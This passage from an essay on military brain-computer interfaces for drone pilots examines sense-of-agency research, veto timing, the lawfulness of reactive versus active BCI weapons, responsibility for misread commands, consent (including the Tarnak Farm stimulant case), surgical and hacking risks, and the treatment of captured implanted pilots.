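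Enemark's comparison with ordinary displays is also untested. His argument requires a BCI to make people trust a machine more than a screen does, and people already trust screens too much. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado believed a symbol on a display. Kamienski describes a study by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave in which people followed incorrect AI advice nearly 80% of the time without a brain interface. Researchers could test the comparison by giving people the same wrong advice on a screen and through stimulation they had learned to interpret, then comparing how often they followed it. They could also ask participants afterwards which of their judgements had come from the machine.

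Researchers have studied commands going the other way, from the brain to a machine. Psychologists call the feeling of causing and controlling an action the *sense of agency*. They can measure it by asking people about it or by having them estimate the time between an action and its effect. When people press a key voluntarily and hear a tone a moment later, they tend to judge the gap to be shorter than when something else makes the finger move. Researchers therefore treat a shorter estimate as an indirect sign of a sense of agency.

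In *How using brain-machine interfaces influences the human sense of agency* (2021), Caspar, De Beir and colleagues analysed data from 27 people who pressed a key with their own finger and later made a robotic hand press it by imagining a movement of their right hand. An electrode cap read their brain signals. A tone sounded after each press, and the volunteers estimated the delay between the two. On average, the estimates did not differ between the real hand and the robotic one, and the data were nearly five times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one.

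The overall averages were similar because differences at the shortest and longest delays roughly cancelled out. At the shortest delay, people's estimates averaged 210 milliseconds with their own hand and 290 with the robotic hand, which suggests less agency with the robot. At the longest delay, they averaged 624 with their own hand and 541 with the robotic hand. Fatigue might explain why estimates with the robotic hand varied less with the true delay. The volunteers always used the robotic hand after their own, and rated their mental fatigue at 6.1 out of 10 afterwards, compared with 3.1 after using their own hand.

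The direct ratings are easier to interpret. Caspar and colleagues asked people after each press whether the robotic hand had moved by their own will. People whose signals the software read more accurately felt more in control, though nobody had told them their accuracy scores. This supports the case for holding operators responsible, since it suggests that people can tell to some extent when a BCI is doing what they intend. But the hand also sometimes moved when the person had imagined nothing, which would be a dangerous error if the BCI controlled a missile.

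Evans, Gale and colleagues (2015), in *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions*, found that people felt less in control when what they saw did not match what the software had decoded from their brains. But they could still feel strongly in control when the mismatch corrected an action they were controlling badly, so they sometimes took credit for what the machine had done if it looked like what they wanted. This is probably the nearest thing to laboratory evidence for convergence, but it concerns simple actions, and taking credit for a machine's steering is very different from mistaking its judgement about an airliner for one's own.

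Kamienski writes that some patients with deep-brain stimulation have felt "like a machine" or an "electric doll", as if their actions were no longer really theirs. These patients noticed that something was wrong, which a converged pilot by definition would not. Their implants also stimulate the brain to treat illness and do not carry commands to a machine, so their experiences are more relevant to devices that adjust a pilot's mental state than to devices that stop a drone.

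Kamienski fears that such a device could act as a "cognitive autocorrect". Software that detects anxiety and stimulates the brain to reduce it might also remove the unease that would have made a pilot check a target again. The pilot would have agreed to wear the device but would not know when it had intervened. This worry is more pressing than Enemark's scenario because it requires no transmission of thoughts, only a somewhat better version of equipment already used in medicine.

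A brain implant used by a man with tetraplegia, paralysis of all four limbs, is closer to a weapon control. It decodes the movement he intends from activity in his motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement, and electrical stimulation of his muscles then moves his hand. *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity* re-analyses experiments in which he rated how strongly he felt he had caused each movement. Activity in his motor cortex varied with those ratings. If this holds in other people, an interface might one day record whether its user felt responsible for a command, which would interest a court. So far the implant data come from one person, though the study also includes healthy volunteers wearing electrode caps.

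### The last moment to change one's mind

A person can feel in control of an action without being able to call it off. Before people make a spontaneous movement, a slow electrical signal called the *readiness potential* builds up over the brain's motor areas, sometimes for more than a second. A BCI could save time by acting on this signal, but only if the person would have gone through with the movement anyway.

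Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues (2015), in *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements*, tested whether people can still cancel a movement once the signal has begun. Ten volunteers played a game against a computer, which *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* describes in detail. They won a point by pressing a button on the floor while a light was green, and lost one if they pressed it after the light had turned red. At first the light turned red at random, and people won about two thirds of the rounds. When the computer began reading their brain signals and turning the light red whenever it predicted a press, they won only about a third.

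Sensors on the calf showed when the leg muscles became active. If the red light came more than about 200 milliseconds before that, people could cancel without any visible movement. If it came later, they could not help starting to move, though they could sometimes stop before they reached the button. In some rounds the computer recorded its prediction without changing the light, and the person went on to press the button. Many of those predictions came early enough that the person could probably have stopped if the light had turned red.

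The exact figure is not settled. *Probing for Intentions* cites work by Matsuhashi and Hallett that puts the limit at about 130 milliseconds. Either way, a weapon that fired when the readiness potential began could fire while the soldier was still free to change their mind. The Berlin group concludes that no critical action should be triggered this way, because the gain in speed takes away people's chance to reconsider.

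Applying the limit to the braking studies gives a rough idea of how much time a BCI can save without taking a choice away. In Haufe's driving simulator, brain and muscle sensors saved 130 milliseconds, and most drivers had probably passed the point of no return by then. Nguyen and Chung's software reacted about 600 milliseconds before the driver did, when the driver might still have decided to steer round the obstacle. If this comparison is roughly right, almost all the time a BCI can save beyond the last fifth of a second is time in which the operator could have decided otherwise.

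The comparison is rough, because braking is a response to an outside event, while the volunteers in the game chose when to move. Their choice also affected nothing but a point in the game. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* cites experiments suggesting that the readiness potential may not appear before more deliberate choices. A decision to kill ought to be deliberate. If the experiments are right, software trained on idle button presses might miss a considered decision to fire and respond mainly to impulses.

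### Koecke's weapon review

A state that wanted to connect a BCI to a weapon would have to ask whether the law allowed it. In *Merging man and machine*, Koecke (2025) carries out a weapon review of two imaginary systems. In both, a soldier controls an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun and a camera that can look in every direction.

In the active system, the soldier looks around through the camera, finds a target and imagines pressing a button with the right hand. The computer recognises the resulting brain signal and the gun fires.

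In the reactive system, the computer shows the soldier pictures of the surroundings, one every 200 to 500 milliseconds. About 250 to 500 milliseconds after a target appears, the soldier's brain responds to it, and that response fires the gun before the soldier is aware of having seen anything. By then the soldier may well be looking at the next picture.

Koecke first argues that the soldier has not become a weapon, because a weapon is an instrument and the soldier can still observe, judge and leave the system. A soldier would still be a person, not a weapon, even if somebody fused a gun to their hand.

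She does think the soldier becomes part of a *means of warfare*, a wider category that includes whole weapon systems. Her test is whether the system can work without that particular person. An enemy could fire a captured rifle but not this vehicle's weapons, because only the soldier's mind can trigger them. The soldier is therefore both a combatant with all the usual rights and duties and a component that the state must review.

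This test seems too broad. A pistol that unlocks only with its owner's fingerprint is also useless to an enemy, and nobody would call the owner part of the pistol. But Koecke's conclusions do not really depend on the test, since a state would have to review the vehicle and its controls anyway. Lubell and Al-Khateeb reach a similar conclusion more simply. They argue that weapons normally serve a person's intention, whereas some BCIs can shape that intention. A review may therefore need to cover how reliable the system's alerts are and how they affect the soldier's decisions. They would exempt some devices, such as one that only monitors a soldier's health.

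Koecke next asks whether each system allows the soldier to obey the rules on distinction and proportionality. She uses an example from the computer scientist Noel Sharkey, in which a man without a uniform fires a rifle near a platoon. He looks like an attacker, but he has just shot a wolf that took one of his goats. The active system lets the soldier hesitate and look for the wolf, whereas the reactive one may fire the gun just because the soldier sees a man with a rifle.

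A 2017 study cited by Koecke suggests how often such a system might go wrong even in easy cases. People viewed pictures shown rapidly and had to engage anyone carrying a gun but spare anyone without one. Median error rates were between 5% and 12%, depending on the set-up. If the error rate was the same for both kinds of picture, a gun connected to these viewers would fire at between 5 and 12 of every 100 unarmed people shown.

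Finally she asks how much control the soldier needs. One possibility is to test the system beforehand: soldiers would react to pictures in a simulator and then review them at leisure, and the state would approve the system if the fast reactions nearly always matched the considered judgements. Koecke rejects this because the duty to take constant care to spare civilians continues throughout an operation. An obvious way to take care is available, which is to let the same soldier decide consciously. (She also rejects the argument that the pace of combat makes this impractical.)

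Koecke therefore requires the soldier to be able to supervise their own reactions and cancel an attack. She spells out this requirement using three elements from Kwik's survey of meaningful human control. The soldier can understand the reactive system and its typical errors, choose when to use it, and limit it, for example by capping the number of targets. However, the soldier cannot veto a shot, because the signal that fires the gun comes before awareness. For this reason, Koecke finds the reactive system unlawful in itself, however carefully anyone uses it, but finds the active system lawful.

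The finding on reactive firing is plausible, but it depends on a live link being necessary, and Kwik left open whether it is. Koecke's claim that a reactive soldier can at best equal an active one is also an empirical assumption, since a brain may respond to something the person never consciously notices. She acknowledges another difficulty herself, which is that precautions could be understood to concern particular attacks and so could not make a weapon unlawful in advance. A state that took this view could lawfully buy the reactive system but would have to take constant care whenever it used it.

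Koecke seems to approve the active system too quickly. She treats an imagined button press as equivalent to a real one, but software has to decode the imagined press, and Caspar's robotic hand sometimes moved when nobody had asked it to. Her standard is that a soldier who intends to attack only lawful targets should predictably do so. A BCI that picks the wrong one of two imagined finger movements 19% of the time, like the one at Carnegie Mellon, would fail that standard even if every command was conscious. An active BCI can therefore be lawful, but only once tests show that it rarely fires without an order.

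### Does proportionality need words?

The legal scholar Gregor Noll, whose argument Koecke discusses, goes further than she does. He argues that a soldier acting below the level of consciousness could never comply with the rule of proportionality. In his view, a person must argue with themselves, using language and reason, to weigh civilian deaths against military advantage. Without this inner argument, he holds, nobody is applying the law.

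Koecke replies that soldiers in the heat of combat also don't put the question into words and debate it before they fire, yet lawyers accept that they can act proportionately. She points to the ICRC's commentary on Additional Protocol I, which calls proportionality above all a matter of "common sense and good faith" and allows a fairly broad margin of judgement. Perhaps a trained brain can make such an estimate without the soldier's awareness. She thinks the problem with the reactive system is that the soldier cannot guide, predict or veto the result.

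Her reply succeeds against the literal claim about language, because an experienced commander may see at once that a strike would kill too many people, just as a chess player sees that a move is bad. But Noll could reasonably answer that this commander can usually give reasons afterwards and would have judged differently if there had been a school next to the target. A soldier using the reactive system may be unable to give any reason, because they were not aware of deciding.

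Another, more practical problem is that the brain response the system detects only marks a picture as containing what the viewer was looking for. It does not indicate how many bystanders are in the picture or how valuable the target is. For the response to reflect proportionality, soldiers would have to learn to search for "a target that would be proportionate to attack" as readily as for "a person with a gun". No study that Koecke cites comes close to showing that they can. By the end of her article, she has moved some way towards Noll's position, since she defends the veto as the moment when a soldier can step back and weigh the reasons.

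### A reactive BCI that can only stop an attack

Koecke's article is about using a BCI to fire. Most of her objections do not apply to a reactive BCI that could only halt an attack.

Distinction and proportionality limit attacks, and nobody breaks either rule by failing to attack, so a false alarm in a device that can only stop attacks raises neither objection. The missing veto also matters much less, because a pilot whose drone has paused can look at the target and let the attack continue, whereas a soldier cannot call back a bullet that a reactive system has fired. A two-second pause is ten times as long as the 200 milliseconds that Schultze-Kraft's volunteers needed to cancel a movement, though still short for identifying an unfamiliar aircraft.

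What the drone does by default after the pause matters. If it resumes unless the pilot objects, the attack will go ahead even if the pilot is still confused after two seconds and has approved nothing. If it waits for the pilot to confirm, as the MIT robot waited for a gesture, the attack will not go ahead when a confused pilot fails to respond.

The objection still partly holds where stopping is itself dangerous, as with a gun that protects a ship from a missile. An involuntary stop there can kill people just as an involuntary shot can, so the Berlin group's warning about critical actions applies in full.

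Enemark's convergence argument hardly applies to such a device if it only reads the brain, because the AI's output still reaches the pilot through a screen, and the pilot can doubt it as much or as little as before. If the device is two-way, his argument applies. A pilot who experienced the AI's mistake as their own perception would also feel no surprise, so the device would have no error signal to detect. An air force that wanted to use the pilot's brain reactions to catch the AI's mistakes would do better not to feed the AI's conclusions directly into the same brain.

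The most serious danger is probably that an air force could take the absence of an alarm signal as evidence that the pilot saw the target and implicitly approved the attack. An involuntary reaction can be a good reason to hold fire, but the lack of one does not show consent. Suppose a drone attacks an airliner, and the records show no sign of alarm in the drone pilot's brain. The pilot may have been looking elsewhere, the cap may have missed the signal, or the display may have shown only a convincing label.

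### Who answers for a misread brain?

When a pilot fires with a button, investigators can usually establish whether the pilot pressed it. With a BCI, software first has to interpret a signal that may be ambiguous. Gielas points out that after an accidental killing it would be hard to tell whether the user intended the command, the device malfunctioned, or the decoding software was at fault. Kamienski asks whether the soldier, the commander or the manufacturer should be held responsible.

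Lubell and Al-Khateeb explain that criminal law normally treats people as either in control of their actions or not, and requires a guilty state of mind. They think BCIs strain this division, because commanders or an AI may have influenced what the soldier thought. Who is to blame depends on what went wrong, so the table applies these principles to five cases in which a weapon kills civilians. No court has decided such a case, so the last column is a judgement about where blame would most plausibly fall.

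| What happened | What the operator intended | Who would most plausibly answer |
|---|---|---|
| The software decoded "hold" as "fire" | Not to attack | Whoever approved or used the device despite knowing its error rate; the maker, if it hid the fault |
| The operator idly imagined pressing the button | Nothing | Whoever approved a design that fires on a single imagined movement |
| A reactive device fired on an unnoticed response | Nothing at that moment | The state and officials who approved it; the operator, if they knew the risk |
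| AI data felt like the operator's own judgement | To attack what seemed a lawful target | Often nobody for an intentional crime; possibly those who fielded an untested system |
| A commander used the device to influence the operator | Unclear | The commander, much as if they had given an order |

A stray thought could also fire the weapon. People can normally imagine doing terrible things without doing them, and the law does not punish them for it. An active BCI that works by imagined movement removes that protection, because imagining the button press is the command. The software could decode the signal perfectly and still fire when the operator had not decided to. A physical safety switch that let the BCI fire only while the operator held down a lever would largely solve the problem, but it would lose some of the speed that was the reason for having a BCI.

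An operator who did not intend the attack can still be responsible for it. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, responsibility can come from an earlier choice, as it does for a drunk driver. A pilot who knew that the cap misread one command in five, and freely took off with it connected to live weapons, made such a choice. A pilot whose superiors ordered them to wear it, or who never saw the test results, may not have. Chatham House gives a comparable rule for drugs, under which soldiers who lose the capacity to control their behaviour are not criminally responsible unless the cause was voluntary intoxication. It adds that neurostimulation could raise the same problem by giving somebody else control of a soldier's actions.

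BCIs could also make commanders liable for more. For some war crimes, commanders are liable if they should have known what their troops were about to do. Lubell and Al-Khateeb argue that a commander who receives a continuous stream of data from soldiers' brains may find it harder to claim not to have known. If the data showed that a pilot was too exhausted to judge targets, the commander might be expected to have noticed and taken the pilot off the task.

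Gielas suggests that recordings of brain activity could help investigators by showing how stressed or overloaded an operator was when they acted. This might let them tell an honest mistake from misconduct. But investigators cannot check whether the decoder was wrong from a log that contains only its conclusions, because an entry of "fire" would look the same whether or not the operator meant to fire. They would need the raw signals and a second, independent way of interpreting them. Without these, it would be hard to disprove a guilty operator's claim that the device was at fault, and an innocent operator could face a record of a command they never gave.

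A stop-only device creates a less obvious form of the same problem. Suppose the pilot notices the airliner and relies on the cap to halt the drone, but the cap misses the signal. The pilot intended to save the passengers but did nothing that anyone could see. An ordinary cancel button beside the BCI would help the passengers if the cap failed, and would also give the pilot a clear duty to press it once aware of the mistake.

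## What does augmentation risk for the person who is augmented?

An augmentation that helps a pilot avoid shooting down airliners could still harm the pilot. Implant surgery can injure the brain, and a commander or a hacker might misuse the brain data that a device records. An enemy might refuse to treat a captured pilot as a prisoner of war if the pilot's implant could still direct a drone. An air force that adds these risks should be able to show that the benefits justify them and that the pilot had a choice, even though soldiers accept greater dangers in combat.

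### Can a pilot refuse?

A military pilot who declines a brain implant may be disobeying an order, which is an offence, whereas a civilian who declines one usually loses only the implant. Even without an order or a threat, an air force can put pressure on ambitious pilots by reserving its best flying jobs for those who accept. Loyalty adds to the pressure. If one member of a squadron turns down a stimulant, somebody else has to fly the longest missions, and few pilots want a tired friend to fly in their place.

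Consent is already a problem at the research stage. Enemark notes that soldiers who take part in research may not be free to give or withdraw it. Withdrawing is simple with a pill, because the pilot can decline the next one, but with an implant it may require another operation.

A voluntary scheme can still put pressure on people. The Naval Strike and Air Warfare Center's *Performance Maintenance During Continuous Flight Operations* (2000) includes a consent form that pilots signed to receive the amphetamine Dexedrine, which American regulators had not approved for fatigue. Pilots declared that the decision was theirs alone and that nobody could punish them for refusing, but they also acknowledged that if they refused when the drug seemed necessary, their commander might, on a doctor's advice, declare them unfit to fly the mission. The Air Force used the form too, according to the Virginian-Pilot's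 *Navy To Tighten Control Of Pills* (2003). In *Stimulant is pilots' last tool* (2003), Air Force general Daniel Leaf defends the form by pointing out that it describes the drug as voluntary in six places.

The clause about fitness is reasonable in itself. A pilot who is about to fall asleep endangers other people, and an air force should ground that pilot whether or not a drug is available. The clause becomes unfair when the air force plans missions so long that hardly anyone can fly them without the drug, because taking it is then a condition of the job. In the Los Angeles Times article *Air Force May Have a Bitter Pill to Swallow*, an Air Force spokeswoman said that pilots sometimes had to fly for more than 10 to 12 hours, that fatigue had contributed to nearly 100 accidents, and that the service had never attributed an accident to stimulants.

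Many pilots wanted the stimulant pills. The Virginian-Pilot cites a survey of 464 pilots from the 1991 Gulf War, in which 58% reported taking stimulants occasionally and 17% regularly. Of those who took them, 61% called them essential to the mission. At least a quarter of the pilots apparently took none, so pilots could refuse. In one successful fighter squadron in that war, the commander required every pilot to carry the pills but let them decide whether to take any.

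Refusing an implant would probably have more serious consequences. If an air force designed its fighters so that only a pilot with a BCI could supervise five drones, a pilot who refused would lose the job, not just one night's mission. Consent is more fairly judged by whether someone who refuses keeps their rank, pay and a comparable post than by the wording of a form.

### Tarnak Farm

The best-known dispute about consent to a military drug followed a bombing in Afghanistan. On the night of 17 April 2002, two American F-16 pilots, Majors Harry Schmidt and William Umbach, had finished their mission and were on their way to meet a refuelling aircraft. Below them, Canadian soldiers were practising with live ammunition at Tarnak Farm, a range near Kandahar. The pilots saw the flashes and thought somebody was shooting at them. Air Force Magazine's *“Friendly Fire” Pilot Loses Appeal* (2004),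 which includes the magazine's earlier coverage, gives the sequence:

1. The pilots asked controllers aboard a radar aircraft for permission to work out exactly where the fire was coming from.
2. Schmidt descended and asked to fire his cannon. The air operations centre told the controllers to refuse and asked for more information.
3. Schmidt reported men on a road and what looked like artillery, and announced that he was attacking in self-defence. About five seconds later he released a 500-pound guided bomb.
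4. Thirty-eight seconds after his self-defence call, the pilots heard over the radio that there were friendly troops at Kandahar.

The bomb killed four Canadians and wounded eight. The Air Force charged both pilots with involuntary manslaughter and assault, for which they faced up to 64 years in prison.

Both pilots had taken Dexedrine during the flight, in doses of 5 to 10 milligrams. They had been in Afghanistan for more than a month, using stimulants to stay awake and sedatives to sleep. Their lawyers argued that the drug might have impaired the pilots' judgement. They also argued that the pilots had no real choice, because commanders had ordered them to take the pills and threatened to discipline them if they refused. The Globe and Mail's *U.S. Pilots 'Guinea Pigs,' Lawyer Says* reports that Schmidt's lawyer, Charles Gittins, called the programme a "science project" with pilots as guinea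 pigs.

Gittins was more cautious, telling the Los Angeles Times that he did not know whether the drug had affected the pilots' perceptions. He acknowledged that the drug was not at the heart of his case and put more weight on the Air Force's failure to warn the pilots about the exercise. A former NASA fatigue researcher compared doses of this size to a little caffeine, but said the effect would depend on how much the pilots had taken in the preceding weeks.

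The American investigation criticised the use of amphetamines but concluded that they were not a factor. It blamed the pilots for recklessness and for breaking the rules of engagement, and also found confusion in their chain of command. The Canadian Board of Inquiry's *Final Report* traces the accident to Schmidt's initial mistake of taking a training exercise for anti-aircraft fire. Expectation then seems to have led him to see a weapon that was not there. The board also blamed the squadron's planners, who had filtered out information about the range that might have prevented the attack.

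The case never reached a court-martial. The Air Force dropped the manslaughter and assault charges against Schmidt in June 2003, according to *Friendly Fire*, from the Canadian broadcaster CBC. Umbach accepted a reprimand and retired. In July 2004 a general found Schmidt guilty of dereliction of duty, reprimanded him and fined him $5,672.

Tarnak Farm is therefore weak evidence that stimulants make pilots dangerous. Other causes explain the bombing well enough, although no inquiry could establish how Schmidt would have acted without the drug. The case better shows what can happen when consent is doubtful. The lawyers said commanders had forced the pilots to take the pills, the Air Force pointed to its consent form, and no court decided who was right. If an air force presses its pilots to accept an augmentation, it is hard to see how it can hold them fully responsible for any harm the augmentation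 helps cause.

### Surgery and what comes after it

The case for an implant is strongest when the patient has no alternative. A paralysed man who can move a cursor again gains a great deal and may reasonably accept a risk of bleeding or infection. A healthy pilot can already press a button by hand, and judging by the figures for Neuralink's first patient, an implant would not save any time, so even a small surgical risk is hard to justify. International human rights law similarly requires experiments to have the subject's free consent and a reasonable balance between risk and benefit.

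The risks depend on the device. Lubell and Al-Khateeb rate the surgery as high-risk for most implants but low-risk for those inserted through a blood vessel. They also warn that even a device that is easy to remove can change the brain in ways that are hard to reverse. Brains adapt to what they do repeatedly, and a pilot might spend thousands of hours training with a cap. Nobody knows whether this would be harmful. Mantellassi and Madziwa list the long-term physical and psychological effects of military neurotechnology and the return to an unaugmented life as open questions.

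That return could be difficult. When a pilot with an implant leaves the air force, there are three options, and none is attractive:

- **Remove it.** This means a second operation, for a person who may feel perfectly well.
- **Switch it off and leave it in.** The veteran then lives with unused hardware that could complicate later scans or surgery.
- **Keep it running.** Somebody has to maintain it for decades, and the air force has to accept that a civilian is carrying military equipment, some of it perhaps secret.

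An implant also depends on its maker. The American company Second Sight sold the Argus II, an implant that gave blind people limited artificial vision. When the company ran into financial trouble around 2020, it stopped supporting the device, and more than 350 users around the world could no longer count on repairs or replacement parts. A veteran whose commander had encouraged the operation would have an even stronger claim to lifelong care than these users, who had chosen their implants for themselves.

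Armed forces keep some aircraft flying for half a century, often long after the manufacturer has stopped making them, and they could do the same for implants. They could require a company to hand over its designs if it stopped supporting a device, and set aside money for future surgery. This would probably work if they did it before the first implant surgery. But they maintain old aircraft because they still need them, and they would not have that reason to maintain a veteran's implant.

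Some people think these worries are excessive, because soldiers already risk death and armed forces already require vaccinations. The comparison with vaccines is fair for an augmentation that is well tested and protects the soldier, but less convincing for an implant that would save less time than a better display would.

### Hacked signals

A BCI connected to a network gives an enemy something new to attack. Mantellassi and Madziwa write that an attacker might steal the data, disable the device, or feed it false signals, which researchers have shown could cause unwanted movements. The effect would depend on what the BCI controls. If it could fire a weapon, a false signal might kill somebody. If it could only stop attacks, false signals could make the drones hold fire mid-battle, and blocking the real signal could let an attack on an airliner go ahead. An ordinary cancel button would help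 with a blocked signal but not with a false one.

Mantellassi and Madziwa avoid the phrase "brain hacking" because an attacker breaks into a connected device, not into a brain. That correction is sensible for a cap that only reads brain signals, but it is less reassuring for a device that also stimulates the pilot's brain, because an attacker who controlled the device might also control the stimulation.

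The best reply is that drones already depend on radio links, so a BCI adds one more weak point to a system that has several. Engineers can also make that weak point hard to reach by wiring a BCI cap to the aircraft. Implants are harder to protect, since they need either a wireless link or a socket through the skin, which can become infected.

Lubell and Al-Khateeb consider an enemy who disables hundreds of BCIs at once with an electromagnetic pulse or malicious software. Such an attack might break the rule against causing superfluous injury if it damaged users' brains. It could also harm medics and wounded soldiers, whom it is illegal to attack. The law might therefore restrain a careful enemy, but a careless one could still injure users through their implants.

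### Who sees the brain data?

Data from a pilot's brain could show commanders that the pilot is too tired to supervise five drones, and Lubell and Al-Khateeb suggest that it might even give early warning of a soldier who is about to break the law. But the same recordings could reveal much more than commanders need to know. Gielas (2025), in *Warfare at the speed of thought*, warns that continuous monitoring would intrude on soldiers' emotions and intentions and could lead to unauthorised surveillance and coercion. Mantellassi and Madziwa add that armed forces might discriminate against people based on what they infer from such data.

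Suppose a workload monitor shows that a pilot was overloaded in four of the last five exercises. The squadron could use this record as intended, to give the pilot fewer drones, but a promotion board could also use it to choose somebody else. Pilots who knew this would have a reason to fit the cap badly or avoid difficult exercises, which would also make the monitor less useful for safety.

Pilots already accept cockpit recorders and medical examinations, so some monitoring is tolerable. The system could analyse the signals on the device, send the commander only a warning that the pilot is overloaded, and lock away the raw recording for accident investigators. Somebody outside the chain of command would have to hold the key, because a commander who held it could order the recording's release.

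### The prisoner who might still be armed

Suppose a pilot with an implant ejects over enemy territory while three of the drones are still flying nearby. Enemy soldiers reach the pilot, who raises both hands. Normally this makes the pilot *hors de combat*, and the soldiers may not attack the pilot.

Enemark argues that a brain implant could undermine a drone pilot's protection from harm after capture. If the captors could not jam the implant, the pilot might be able to direct a drone's weapons from captivity, and the captors could reasonably regard the pilot as a continuing threat. He thinks they would still be morally permitted to stop the pilot's brain from sending signals, by killing the pilot or forcibly removing the implant. He also fears that captors would come to suspect every captured pilot and harm even those without implants.

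Amanda McAllister argues in a 2019 article, which Enemark draws on, that soldiers fused to a weapon probably cannot surrender believably unless the implant has an off mechanism that their captors can see and verify. She concludes that states need a new Geneva Convention. Delbrassine (2021) sets out her argument and disagrees with it in *A Cyborg Soldier Is a Soldier Like Any Other*.

Article 41 of Additional Protocol I protects people who are in the enemy's power, who clearly express an intention to surrender, or who cannot defend themselves because of wounds or sickness, provided they abstain from any hostile act and do not try to escape. This condition concerns what prisoners do rather than what they are capable of, so a prisoner who is trained to kill with bare hands keeps the protection until they attack somebody. A pilot who does not use the implant is abstaining in the same way, and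 captors who killed that pilot as a precaution would be breaking the law. Forcibly removing the implant would also be hard to justify, since the Third Geneva Convention forbids physical mutilation and any medical experiment that a prisoner's own treatment does not require.

Enemark is making a moral argument, so the law does not settle it. But his argument has a similar weakness, because he treats a prisoner's ability to do harm as enough to make them a target, even when the captors have safer ways to deal with the danger.

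McAllister's point about evidence is stronger. Guards cannot observe a prisoner's thoughts the way they can see a prisoner reach for a rifle. Lubell and Al-Khateeb describe an even harder case, in which an implant keeps transmitting what a soldier sees and hears after the soldier has lost consciousness. An unconscious person is not committing a hostile act, so Article 41 should still protect them, but the captors have a good reason to want the transmission to stop.

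How far they can stop it depends on the device:

| Device | What captors can do | Is the pilot a continuing threat? |
|---|---|---|
| Worn cap | Take it off | No |
| Implant that needs a separate radio | Take the radio away | No, unless another receiver is nearby |
| Implant with its own transmitter | Jam or shield it | Only until they do |
| Implant with a verifiable off switch | Check that it is off | Only if they distrust the check |
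| Implant that captors can neither jam nor check | Move the pilot away from the drones | Possibly, while armed drones are in range |

Enemark limits his argument to implants that captors cannot jam, which may be hard to build. An implant has little room for a battery or an aerial, so it would probably need a larger external transmitter to reach a drone several kilometres away. A pilot who ejected would leave behind a transmitter in the aircraft, and captors could take one in the flight suit. The drones will also run out of fuel, so the threat is likely to last for hours at most.

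Delbrassine thinks existing law is adequate because captors could jam the implant's signal from a distance or put a shielding helmet on the pilot, who would then be no more dangerous than any other captured pilot. This works only if the captors know about the implant and have the equipment. A small patrol that finds the pilot within minutes, with armed drones overhead, may have neither. Delbrassine suggests armies could give all their soldiers automatic jammers or develop ways to detect implants, but he accepts that both depend on future technology.

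An off switch would help in those first minutes. Lubell and Al-Khateeb propose that a surrendering soldier declare the implant, demonstrate that it no longer works as a weapon, and let the captors verify that it has stopped transmitting. They expect the last step to be the hardest, because neither side will want to reveal how its equipment works. If captors can operate the switch, an enemy could also learn to use it during a battle. Designers could reduce this danger by requiring physical contact with the pilot's head.

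An implant that could only stop attacks would avoid most of the problem, because a prisoner could not use it to call in a strike on the captors and might even use it to protect them. But the captors would have to believe that the implant could do nothing else, and their only evidence would be the prisoner's word.

The hardest part of Enemark's argument to answer concerns suspicion. A soldier who pretended to surrender while silently directing a strike through a brain-computer interface (BCI) would be committing perfidy, which means betraying an enemy's trust in the law's protections. Lubell and Al-Khateeb fear that if BCIs became common, soldiers would assume their prisoners had hidden ones and would be less willing to spare them. A pilot without an implant would be in the worst position, with no device to declare or switch off to reassure their captors.

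This is speculative, since no armed force is known to have given its pilots such implants. Soldiers have long experience of prisoners who might be hiding a grenade or a radio, and they are supposed to search them, not shoot them. But a search could miss an implant that stayed silent until its owner used it. Captors might then be unable to tell which pilots had implants, so an air force considering them would also have to think about the pilots who refused, who would share the danger of capture.

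The law requires captors to give prisoners medical care, but even captors who want to comply would not have a manual for the implant. Lubell and Al-Khateeb suggest that they might have to ask the enemy for instructions, perhaps through the ICRC, and that designers should make implants that any doctor can handle safely. Less scrupulous captors might try to use an implant to extract information, which could amount to torture.

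### Guidelines for augmenting soldiers

Most enhancements directly affect only the person who has them, according to Nextgov's *Could human enhancement turn soldiers into weapons that violate international law?* (2013). A weapon review concerns only whether the weapon is lawful, so it does little to protect an augmented pilot, and that protection has to come from elsewhere.

France has published the most detailed official position. The Defence Ethics Committee's *Opinion on the Augmented Soldier* (2020) permits research on augmentation within limits set by 13 guiding principles (Bourgois, 2021, *Yes to Iron Man, No to Spiderman!*). The opinion covers drugs, prosthetics and implants, including implants that could connect soldiers to weapons. According to OODA Loop, a security news site, France wants to keep its military superiority, but the committee ruled out changes that would affect a soldier's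 humanity or control over the use of force. It also opposed cognitive implants that would interfere with free will, and changes that would make it harder to return to civilian life.

These limits on the armed forces apply even when a soldier is willing, so they are valuable where consent is doubtful. They are also easy to change. Florence Parly, then the defence minister, said that France was not developing invasive augmentations, but she did not rule them out in future. According to IFLScience's *Ethics report gives France permission to create augmented soldiers*, she also said that the government would regularly reassess the opinion.

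In *Enhanced Warfighters*, a 2013 report for the Greenwall Foundation, the philosophers Patrick Lin and Keith Abney and the lawyer Maxwell Mehlman drew up questions for judging each augmentation instead of banning particular ones. The questions cover whether it serves a legitimate military purpose, whether it is necessary, whether its benefits outweigh its risks, whether the soldier has consented, and whether superiors will answer for the result. In an interview published by IEET, a technology-ethics institute, Abney gives the example of a soldier who feels less pain and so can keep fighting, but may not notice a fatal wound. Abney also wants the assessment to include risks to soldiers' families and other civilians.

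This method is more flexible than the French one but easier to abuse, because an air force at war will tend to find almost everything necessary. Applied honestly, though, it is quite demanding. For example, an implant that replaced a pilot's cancel button would fail the necessity test as long as a change to the display could do more.

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a non-binding Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. It treats recordings of brain activity as sensitive data, calls for explicit consent and transparency when employers use neurotechnology, and warns them against using it to monitor productivity. Commanders have powers over pilots that ordinary employers lack, so these protections would matter more in a squadron than in an office. Mantellassi and Madziwa, writing before UNESCO adopted the text, argue that military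 development should follow the principles emerging in civilian life.

Each of the three documents is strongest on a different risk. The French limits would do most for a pilot whose superiors are pressing for an implant, and UNESCO's would do most for one whose commander wants to read the data. Lin, Mehlman and Abney's questions would do most to prevent surgery that brings little benefit. No general principle is specific enough to protect a captured pilot, who needs an implant that the pilot can turn off and an enemy can check.

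Somebody would also have to test devices against such standards. Gielas proposes oversight boards that would certify military BCIs shown to reduce harm to civilians, with faster approval or easier exports for their developers. No such boards existed when she wrote in August 2025, and the Geneva draft of that December set no rules on augmenting operators. Her criteria concern civilians and the laws of war, so a board that also wanted to protect pilots would need to add others, such as a funded plan for removing the device and proof that pilots who refused it had kept their careers.

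## Must operators remain unaugmented?

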